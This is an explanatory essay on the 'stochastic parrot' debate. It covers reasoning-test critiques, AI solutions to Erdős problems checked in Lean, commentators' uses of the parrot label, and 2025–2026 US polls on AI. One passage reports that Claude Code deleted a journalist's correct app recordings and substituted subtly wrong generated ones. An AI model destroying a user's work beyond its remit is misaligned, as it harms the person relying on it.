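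*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test conflates the length of an answer with the difficulty of the problem. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial, but solving it with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. The comment reports a trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models wrote a short program to print the moves instead of listing them, with very high accuracy.

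A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a model gets each move right with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others. It would solve the puzzle with eight disks (255 moves) about 77% of the time, with ten disks (1,023 moves) about 36% of the time, and with 15 disks practically never. Its accuracy on whole puzzles collapses even though its accuracy on each move is constant. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, so failures at those sizes are not evidence about a model's reasoning.

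The objection also has limits. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have recalled it, and the comment describes its testing as preliminary. A constant error rate per move does not explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles. The Apple experiment showed that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by writing out each step, though they may still have known the procedure.

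None of these papers tests a 2026 model, so they don't show whether a current model without tools would still lose its place in a long list of moves. But the broader conclusion many readers drew, that reasoning models fail at anything long and difficult, is no longer true. The mathematical results below depend on long arguments that a single wrong step would have invalidated.

### Predicting orbits without learning the force

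Planetary orbits offer a cleaner test of whether good prediction brings understanding. Kepler described the orbits accurately, and Newton later explained them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on orbits to see whether it would progress from predicting them to learning Newton's law.

Their method, the inductive bias probe, gives the trained model a little information about a new task and examines how the model extrapolates, without looking inside the network. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should readily extrapolate to the force on a planet, which is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² for two bodies of masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*. The orbit model predicted trajectories very well, but when Vafa and colleagues searched for the simplest formula that matched its force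 predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

One network recovered the Othello board while another missed the law of gravity, probably because they needed different information to predict well. Listing the legal moves in Othello requires knowing where the discs are, but one can continue an orbit from its shape alone, as Kepler did. Training on prediction favors learning the underlying structure only as far as the predictions depend on it. Missing that structure matters in practice, since Vafa and colleagues found that models with a better inductive bias also did better when trained for new tasks that relied on the same structure.

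This result concerns a model built to predict orbits, so newer chatbots are not evidence for or against it. A current chatbot can quote Newton's law from its training text, which Vafa's model could not do, but quoting the law is different from deriving it from data. The finding therefore matters most for claims that a model will discover new science just by predicting measurements well.

### Problems that nobody had solved

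A critic can always suspect that a model has seen the answer to a test question, or something close to it, and sometimes the critic is right. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had only found solutions already in print.

Testing AI on open problems removes this doubt, but announcements of AI solutions raise others. Companies publicise their successes and seldom their failures, and outsiders rarely learn how many attempts a result took, what it cost or how much a mathematician helped. The research organisation Epoch AI designed a benchmark to address these gaps. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose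 them from 652 unsolved ones as the most interesting and apparently difficult. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Each model had to prove or disprove every conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software checks each step of a proof. It got one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours to work. It had no internet access or human guidance, but it could run mathematical software and consult an offline collection of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program then checked that the proof was valid and that it proved the original conjecture, not an easier one that looked similar.

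GPT-6 Astra, in a version that OpenAI had not yet released, solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then ran Astra again on most of the problems, with varying set-ups and larger budgets. These further attempts do not count towards the score, but they brought the number of conjectures that Astra had solved at least once to five:

| Erdős problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
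|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers in which every selection has a different sum | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

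Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different sum. Continuing to double gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found other sets with this property whose largest number was only about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it need not be, because for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

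Memorisation in the ordinary sense cannot explain these results, because no proof existed to memorise and the repeated solutions differ. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. Astra solved these two problems in all ten of its attempts, while the other four models solved none. That gap is probably not luck, though two problems would normally be too few for ranking models.

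Epoch AI retried 56 of the 63 unsolved conjectures, for a total of 172 attempts on them, and none succeeded. Computation for all attempts, including those that produced the five solutions, cost over $220,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes breakthroughs by AI as "real but still fairly uncommon". The scores may well understate the models' ability in mathematics, because a model that finds a correct argument still has to write it in Lean. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the 18-page proof could cite.

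According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's manuscripts and what a checked proof certifies

That release, in October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased OpenAI model. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. If the manuscripts are correct, they are far stronger evidence than Epoch's benchmark run.

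Verification was incomplete when OpenAI released the papers. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that roughly 42% of the main results had Lean versions, and OpenAI said that some of the others could contain errors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that an independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it did not publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised people to treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model themselves. His doubt concerns how the model reached the results, which does not affect the validity of a Lean proof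 of the right statement.

However, a Lean proof does not verify the prose that accompanies it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, with both a paper and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, compared the two and found that they did not match. In one lemma, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Readers who trusted the paper because of the code were relying on a check that did not cover it. Bender and colleagues described a similar problem, in which readers credit fluent text with more backing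 than it has.

The most prominent result was better checked. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the proof and the statement it proves in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had compared that statement with the version in Lean's standard mathematical library, which specialists had already vetted.

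Claude's share of the work is harder to establish. Alpöge chose the approach, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Claude supplied key steps, and Alpöge conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts it had worked out. The result is extraordinary, but because an expert and a model produced it together, it doesn't show what the model would have done alone. Epoch's much smaller result does show what a model can do alone, so it is better evidence on the parrot claim.

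### Which parrot claim survives

The phrase "stochastic parrot" can be a claim about mechanism, that a language model contains only statistics about which words follow which. The interventions on Othello-GPT and Claude refute this by showing that both systems compute intermediate facts that their input does not state, and that changing those facts changes the output. The phrase can also be a claim about ability, that a model only reproduces what people have already written. GPT-6 Astra's proofs refute that for at least one system. Astra had post-training and worked inside a harness with a proof checker, so its proofs do not contradict what Bender and Koller wrote about systems trained on text alone, but they do contradict anyone who applies the phrase in this sense to the products now in use.

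Critics can still make a weaker claim, that the models recombine existing ideas. Scientific American describes another of Astra's results whose key step joined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and credits the model with "superhuman patience" for assembling pieces, not with a profound leap. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the same result "creative and at the same time elementary". The claim may well be true of most AI proofs so far, but Adamczewski and Bloom observe that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques anyway. Recombination therefore does not set the models apart from mathematicians unless someone can name a problem that it could never solve. Bloom picked his 68 problems partly because he expected their solutions to contain important new ideas. Specialists will have to judge whether the 17 solutions found by October do, and they have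 barely begun to digest them.

The warning about reliability has held up best. A model can predict orbits very accurately and still imply an absurd law of force, and an irrelevant number in a school exercise can still lead models to a wrong answer. Mathematicians can tolerate such errors because Lean rejects the failed attempts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rental contract gets one fluent answer with no such check. None of these experiments tests whether the models' words refer to anything, and Astra's proof about sets of numbers is valid either way.

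## How commentators have used the parrot and autocomplete descriptions

Readers can check Aschenbrenner's complaint that mainstream pundits are stuck on "just predicting the next word" against what commentators have published. Some who call a language model a parrot or an autocomplete mean that it doesn't understand its own text, and some are warning about harm or hype. Others predict that models of this kind will stop improving or can never pass a certain limit, and only this prediction contradicts the trend that insiders point to.

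### From a disputed paper to a word of the year

The "stochastic parrot" paper caused a public quarrel before it was published. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, one of its authors, co-led Google's AI ethics team. Google asked her to withdraw the paper from a conference or remove Google employees' names from it. She refused to do either without further discussion, and wrote that she would plan to resign if the company could not explain its request. On 2 December Google replied that it was accepting her resignation. The details are still disputed, but employees protested and the company got much bad press. The paper came out in March 2021, with Gebru's colleague Margaret Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Many people probably first saw the phrase in news about how Google treated a critic, rather than in a debate about what models can do.

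In December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Applying the description to people as well removes the insult, because a parrot can then do whatever people can. In March 2023, *New York* magazine headlined a profile of Bender "You Are Not a Parrot". The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

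### Denying understanding without denying ability

Many writers use such descriptions only to say that a model means nothing by its words. Language Log's *LLMs that quack like a duck* (2025) reproduces a letter from a reader, Chris Zielinski, who wrote that chatbots' language lacks intentionality and that the only intention behind it comes from the person who writes the prompt. In an essay that Slashdot excerpted the same month, the writer states more sternly that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. The "will not" is a forecast only about understanding, and the writer also calls the models "impressive probability gadgets". The essay was also a warning about hype, aimed at the heads of Anthropic and DeepMind, who had talked of models smarter than a Nobel laureate and models that understand the world.

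Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) answered a commentary in *Nature* which claimed that AGI had already arrived. In a parallel version, *What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Cybernetic Forests), he calls a language model "language without intelligence" and adds that language cut off from a mind has turned out to be "remarkably powerful". He objects to treating a model's behaviour as evidence of a mind, arguing that developers design the models to behave as if they had one. This is a fair reply to someone who infers a mind from good conversation, but it has little bearing on capability, which is judged by behaviour.

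Bender and the researcher Alex Hanna published *The AI Con: How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want* in 2025. The subtitle is a warning about what companies claim and what people let them do. Such a warning can be sound even if the models keep improving, and some of the harms may grow as the models improve.

### Chiang's blurry copy of the web

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) gave the public a well-known picture of a language model in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. He began with a floor plan copied on a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. Its three rooms had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13 because the machine had saved space by storing one label and using it three times. Chiang compared ChatGPT to a compressed copy of the web that has lost detail in a similar way. He likened its false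 statements to the wrong labels, which are legible and so plausible that a reader can only catch them by checking the original.

Chiang took seriously the idea that good compression might require understanding. The best way to compress a file of a million sums, he wrote, is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. But GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, had not worked out those rules. It nearly always added or subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but it solved only about one in ten five-digit problems, apparently because it did not carry the one. He concluded that it had a superficial approximation of arithmetic, and suspected that its grasp of economics was no better. He thought ChatGPT seemed to understand more than it did because it paraphrased, and people take a student's paraphrase as a sign of learning.

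Chiang's argument rests on evidence about one model, so a better model could overturn it. He said the analogy with lossy compression would no longer apply if models began to produce text as good as the text they had learned from, so that companies could train new models on it. He suspected that this would take a major breakthrough. In early 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on answers from its reasoning model R1, which meets at least part of his condition. Chiang never predicted that progress would stop, though he closed by asking what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. That was a reasonable question about a chatbot in 2023, but it makes little sense for an agent that writes and runs a new program, because there is no original.

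A week later, Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) offered a different comparison. It treats everything people have written as a random sample of what they might have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and the model adds randomness back to produce some version of the original. A new sentence is then not necessarily the faulty copy of an old one that Chiang's comparison would suggest. But the orange juice comparison doesn't help a reader tell whether the sentence is true, and Chiang's photocopier is still the better warning about that.

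*The New Yorker*, which had published Chiang's argument that compression is a reason to doubt that the models understand, later ran James Somers's essay "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking". As Newport describes it in *When it Comes to AI*, the essay treats compression as a reason to suspect that the models think. Somers starts from a definition of thinking as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen, and finds that next-token prediction resembles this.

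### "Ineradicable defects"

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay for the *New York Times*, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull (2023) went further than Chiang. They called programs like ChatGPT useful in narrow areas such as programming or finding rhymes, but wrote that deep differences from human minds give the programs "ineradicable defects". They predicted that AI could not reach general intelligence as long as systems of this kind dominated the field.

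Chomsky and colleagues argued that intelligence involves explaining things as well as describing and predicting them. A person who drops an apple can describe or predict its fall, and can also say that it would not have fallen without gravity. Machine learning, they argued, can only describe and predict, and cannot tell the possible from the impossible. The 2025 orbit model is a good example, since it predicted the planets' paths well but implied a nonsensical law of force. GPT-6 Astra's proof about Erdős's sets of numbers does not fit their argument well, because it establishes that something is impossible. Astra is very different from the ChatGPT of early 2023, but Chomsky and colleagues had called the defects ineradicable.

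They gave one example that readers could test themselves, writing that a program "may well" take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate". They did not report testing the sentence. They also called correct predictions without explanations pseudoscience, so it is hard to see what success would have changed their minds.

Near the end of the essay, Chomsky and colleagues blame "super-autocomplete" for a fault that ChatGPT's developers had introduced on purpose. Watumull had asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable, and it gave a bland summary of both sides. The essay itself attributes the blandness to ChatGPT's programmers, who restricted it on controversial subjects. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had filled the internet with racist messages in 2016, and OpenAI did not want a repeat. A system that merely completed text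 would have been much less cautious.

Fortune (2023) reported the essay the same day but softened its claim. The essay had said that original and thoughtful discussion was impossible for the technology, whereas Fortune told readers that the technology "might never" be capable of it.

An article on the website Mind Matters (2024) states that language models do not know what words mean or how words relate to the world, "so they cannot" judge whether their text is true, understand causes or think critically. The passage assumes that a system without this knowledge must also lack these abilities, a premise the parrot argument needs to support any conclusion about capability. The article also compares AI start-ups to the dot-com bubble. It appeared in April 2024, two months before Aschenbrenner's essays, and closely fits his description of pundits.

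### Riley's argument from the brain

In November 2025 *The Verge* published an essay by Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, arguing that a model of language is not a model of thought. He relied on a 2024 *Nature* commentary by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson. Brain scans show that people use different networks for language than for solving mathematical problems or guessing what someone else is thinking. People who have lost their language to brain damage can often still do mathematics, follow nonverbal instructions and reason about causes, and babies think before they talk. Riley contrasted this with large language models, which he said would have nothing left without language.

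The neuroscience is strong, but it concerns how the human brain divides its work. A network that learns to predict text could develop separate machinery for the reasoning that the text records. Anthropic's J-space experiment suggests that Claude has such machinery, because the model kept writing fluently when the J-space was blocked, while its reasoning failed. Piantadosi, a psychologist who helped write the commentary on language and thought, evidently doesn't share Riley's view of the models, since he and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a model can infer human concepts from text. The blogger rollofthedice2, in *The Larger Language Mistake*, also disputes that the brain research rules out thinking machines built on language.

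However, Riley saw no obvious reason why training on text should lead to general intelligence, and he predicted that even a system good at many mental tasks would only remix what people already know. Drawing on the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Richard Rorty, he argued that great scientific changes begin when someone becomes dissatisfied with the existing way of describing the world. He thought an AI system would remain a "dead-metaphor machine" because it has no apparent reason to become dissatisfied with its data.

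He made an exception, however, for improvement on narrowly defined tasks. The mathematical results of 2026 could fall under that exception, and none of them is a change on the scale of relativity, so Riley was denying less of the trend than a quick reader might think. The people who shared his essay left out the exception. The headline on the technology site Slashdot was *'AI Can't Think'*, and Futurism described language models as "fundamentally incapable of being intelligent". Under the Lemmy repost, a commenter imagined a founder begging for 10 million dollars more to make "my stochastic parrot" conscious, then for a billion, then for a trillion. The joke is about money, and a reader could enjoy it without having any view on what the next model will do.

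### Replies and a change of mind

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who often writes hopefully about AI, has argued that "next-token predictor" describes pre-training and leaves out post-training. Her point is correct, and it makes the phrase an outdated description of the products, but it does not show that post-training produces understanding. In early 2026 she also reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was sometimes perfect and sometimes "the worst coworker you've ever had". It had deleted her app's correct recordings of English sounds and replaced them with generated ones that were all subtly wrong.

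AGI Friday's writer says he was on "team Stochastic Parrot" for an embarrassingly long time, almost until ChatGPT appeared in 2022. He had dismissed GPT-2 in 2019 and did not extrapolate from GPT-3 a year later. He still thinks it fair to expect language models to hit a wall, although that expectation has been wrong many times. But he now calls it wilful blindness to describe the models as fancy autocorrect that regurgitates its training data. His own view of AI still switches from day to day between "mindblowing" and "pathetic".

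He therefore criticises the description most and is tolerant of the forecast. He has a point, because a person who predicts that progress will stall has at least noticed the trend and made a claim that events can refute. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, probably the best-known sceptic of language models, made this kind of claim in an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, when he said that they had reached a "point of diminishing returns". That claim concerns the rate of improvement, and it can be true or false however the models work inside. When the journalist Casey Newton published an essay against AI scepticism, largely aimed at him, Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that some of it was "dead-on" but that it was also among the most poorly considered things Newton had written.

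### Shumer's essay and its critics

Matt Shumer made the insiders' case to a far larger audience than Aschenbrenner had. He posted *Something Big Is Happening* on X on 10 February 2026, and *Fortune* ran it the next day as *Something big is happening in AI*. Shumer is co-founder and chief executive of the start-up OthersideAI. He works closely with the leading models but does not work for a company that develops them.

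He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. Three weeks later, the world had changed. He thought AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase. He called the gap between public perception and reality "enormous and dangerous", because most people were judging AI by what they had tried in 2023 and 2024. As evidence, he said that in his own job he would describe in plain English what he wanted built, leave for hours, and come back to find it done better than he could have done it. He expected other professions to follow programming. He also cited METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. That length was doubling every four to seven months.

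QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) reports that the essay had 73 million views by that Thursday, but adds that X's counts are not always reliable. SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* equates a similar figure with more than a third of the platform's users, but one person can account for several views.

Some readers liked Matt Shumer's post. The blog ma.tt (2026) called it the post its writer had wanted to send to friends. Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, thought it was a good overview for lay readers, mainly because it was digestible. om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026) complained that the prose took a dozen attempts to get through, but accepted the main point that professions will change. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier replied in *Fortune* with *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt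 Shumer got right* (2026). They agreed that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and his other conclusions irresponsible. In the summary on the Cato Institute's site, they presented AI as a huge opportunity rather than an epidemic to wait out.

Marcus was much harsher. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he called the essay "weaponized hype" and objected that Shumer gave no data for the claim that AI could write whole complex apps without errors. Shumer had also left out that METR's figure refers to tasks that a model completes half the time. Someone who gives a model ten tasks of that length can expect about five to be done correctly, and has to find out which ones. Marcus added that METR's benchmark covers only coding, that a different METR study had found programmers who felt faster but were slower, and that nobody could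 vouch for the security of the generated code. He also recalled that others had failed to reproduce the claimed results of an earlier model of Shumer's.

Even so, Marcus conceded that something had recently changed, as Shumer said, and that users could let the newest systems work more freely. He quoted a friend, a skilled programmer, who had seen the same change and thought it made the systems more dangerous, because people come to trust a tool that is nearly always right. This criticism applies only if the tools have improved. These replies to Shumer dispute how reliable the systems are, how much one man's experience shows, and whether alarm is a useful response. None of them relies on the claim that a model only predicts the next word.

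### Does the press lean towards dismissal or hype?

Critics of the press mostly accuse it of hyping AI. Chomsky and colleagues complained of "hyperbolic headlines". In 2022 Bender answered a *New York Times Magazine* article with an essay that urged readers to "Resist the Urge to be Impressed". Riley and Mind Matters both write of an "AI hype machine", although Riley mainly means company executives. These critics already think that AI is overrated, so they probably notice gushing articles more than dismissive ones. Insiders who complain that the press dismisses AI may well notice the dismissive articles more.

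Researchers usually settle such a dispute with content analysis. They sample articles by a fixed rule, have coders sort each one into categories, and calculate each category's share of the sample. No study appears to have measured how common the next-word dismissal is, so neither complaint can be checked against a figure.

Coding articles as positive or negative would not show how many commentators draw conclusions about future models from the parrot and autocomplete descriptions. *Fortune*'s report on Chomsky's essay opens with chatbots that had "terrorized users", acknowledges that they may help people write code and plan trips, and then reports his doubts. A coder would probably mark the article as negative, even though the reporter does not dismiss chatbots as trivial. A useful study would have to find each place where an article calls a model a parrot or an autocomplete, and record whether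 the writer concludes anything from that description about what later models will be able to do. Aschenbrenner's "mainstream pundits" do exist, in the *New York Times* among other places, but their number will be unknown until someone does such a study.

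## Polls of what the public knows, uses and fears

Most Americans do not think of AI as "just predicting the next word." Insiders' complaint about that phrase, which they aim mainly at commentators, would matter more if the public had adopted it too. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults what an AI system is doing when it answers a question, and offered four answers. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the full dataset. Only 28% chose the answer that the system guesses which words should come next, using patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply.

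Some of the 28% may have guessed, though probably not many. Only 6% chose the hidden human, so if guesses were spread evenly across the four answers, at most 6% guessed word prediction. That leaves at least 22% who chose it because they believed it.

About two-thirds of the sample thought that a chatbot passes on an answer that already exists. This idea implies tighter limits than next-word prediction does, because no database contains the proof of an unsolved problem. Someone who holds it has little reason to expect a later model to do anything new. If a false idea about how chatbots work leads the public to underrate them, it is more likely to be the idea that they look up answers than the idea that they only predict words. However, the poll does not show whether people reason in this way. The database answer is also more reasonable than it looks, because many chatbots now search the web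 before they reply, and none of the four answers described a system that both searches and predicts words.

People knew more about what chatbots are for than about how they work. In the same poll, 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text, and 33% thought programmers had written down rules for them. About half (51%) knew that an AI "hallucination" is something the system made up. Frequent users were more likely than non-users to know how the systems learn. But only 27% of regular users chose word prediction as the way chatbots produce answers, and users were slightly less likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is (49% against 52%).

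Mishra worries that people who believe in the database will trust chatbots too much. But most Americans sound wary when pollsters ask them directly about trust. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, while 76% said only some of the time or hardly ever. Perhaps people are more cautious when they answer a general question about trust than when a chatbot gives them a confident reply.

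In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults to say in their own words which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. In *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew reports that 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or large language models. No category for agents or coding tools reached 3%, although these are the products that have most impressed insiders.

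### How many people use AI, and for what

The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). These figures probably understate the growth, because Pew changed the question. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which included anyone who tried one once and gave up, while the 2026 figure covers people who say they ever use one. Roughly one adult in four uses a chatbot daily, according to the summary of Pew's findings in the Social Science Research Council's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Only 18% of adults are very or extremely confident in their ability to use one.

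Other estimates differ widely, mostly because the questions differ. In the Searchlight poll, about 30% used chatbots at least sometimes. A few weeks later, Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) found that 59% had asked a chatbot a question in the past month. In Searchlight's sample, 42% had never used a chatbot, so a similar share, 58%, had. Many of them evidently use one now and then and would not describe that as "sometimes". The 30% figure is the better guide to how many people have much experience of chatbots.

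Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether people had used AI tools for each of eight activities. Looking into topics they were curious about was by far the most common:

| Activity | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researching topics of interest | 37% | 51% |
| Writing something | not asked | 28% |
| School or work projects | 24% | 27% |
| Analysing data | 17% | 27% |
| Creating images | 16% | 24% |
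| Medical advice | not asked | 20% |
| Personal advice | not asked | 15% |
| Companionship | not asked | 5% |

The share of respondents who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. When Quinnipiac asked people how much AI affected their daily lives, 21% said a lot, 29% some, 30% only a little and 17% not at all.

These answers roughly support what VandeHei and Allen wrote in Axios, that most people find AI modestly useful, like a better search engine. They don't show that users are wrong about the tools they have. None of the eight activities involved handing a long task to an agent, and the question did not cover which model people had used or whether they paid for it. Karpathy's explanation, that many people judge AI by outdated models, may well be right, but testing it would require a different question.

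### Concern before and during 2026

Many Americans were worried about AI long before 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Only 9% felt more excited than concerned. Most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, before Aschenbrenner published his essays, so later advances in AI cannot account for it. Among adults under 30, concern has kept rising and reached 55%.

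The most consistent fear is about jobs. In Pew's June poll, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac asked a similar question with no time limit, and its figure rose faster, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, reported in Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), found 71% concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently and 77% worried that someone could use it to stir up political chaos.

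Quinnipiac also asked in March 2026 whether AI was developing faster than people had expected. About half (51%) said it was, 38% said it was developing about as fast as they had expected, and 8% said not as fast. This question bears more directly than most on the insiders' claim that the public does not see how fast AI is improving. Half of the public had apparently underestimated the pace, as insiders say, but had realized this by the time of the poll. The answers do not show what people had expected or what they thought AI could do by then.

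In September, after a run of public warnings and incidents involving AI agents, several pollsters asked directly about harm to humanity. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. Politico added these up and wrote that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The summary line in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was looser still, because it said that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk" without separating the 26% who chose that answer from the 17% who were almost certain.

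CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac University's September release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found more concern about human misuse (52%) than about autonomous agents (33%) when it asked which worried people more. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

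Two more polls followed in October. In one, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the other, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

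Quinnipiac repeated only one question, and the answers give little support for the idea that the public became more alert to AI over the year. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. By the end of September, 53% did, a smaller change than the March poll's margin of error of 3.3 points. The warnings may have made people think about human survival, but they had no visible effect on how people expected AI to affect their daily lives.

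Many Americans also expect AI to bring some benefits. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% expected it to have a positive effect on medical research, though only 19% expected the same for the economy. People in the CBS survey also thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. They wanted to slow its development, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

VandeHei and Allen contrasted a public that does not understand the hype with builders who fear for humanity. By September, a majority of the public expressed some of that fear, at least when polled. The manager in their column could find AI only modestly useful at work and still be among the 73%.

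### How the wording changes the answer

The share of Americans who worry about human extinction is 33%, 63% or 73%, depending on the poll. YouGov got another figure, 41%, by asking about "a technology" without naming AI. Most of the differences come from the questions asked and from which answers headline writers add together.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
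| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |
| YouGov | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 14% very concerned, 26% somewhat |

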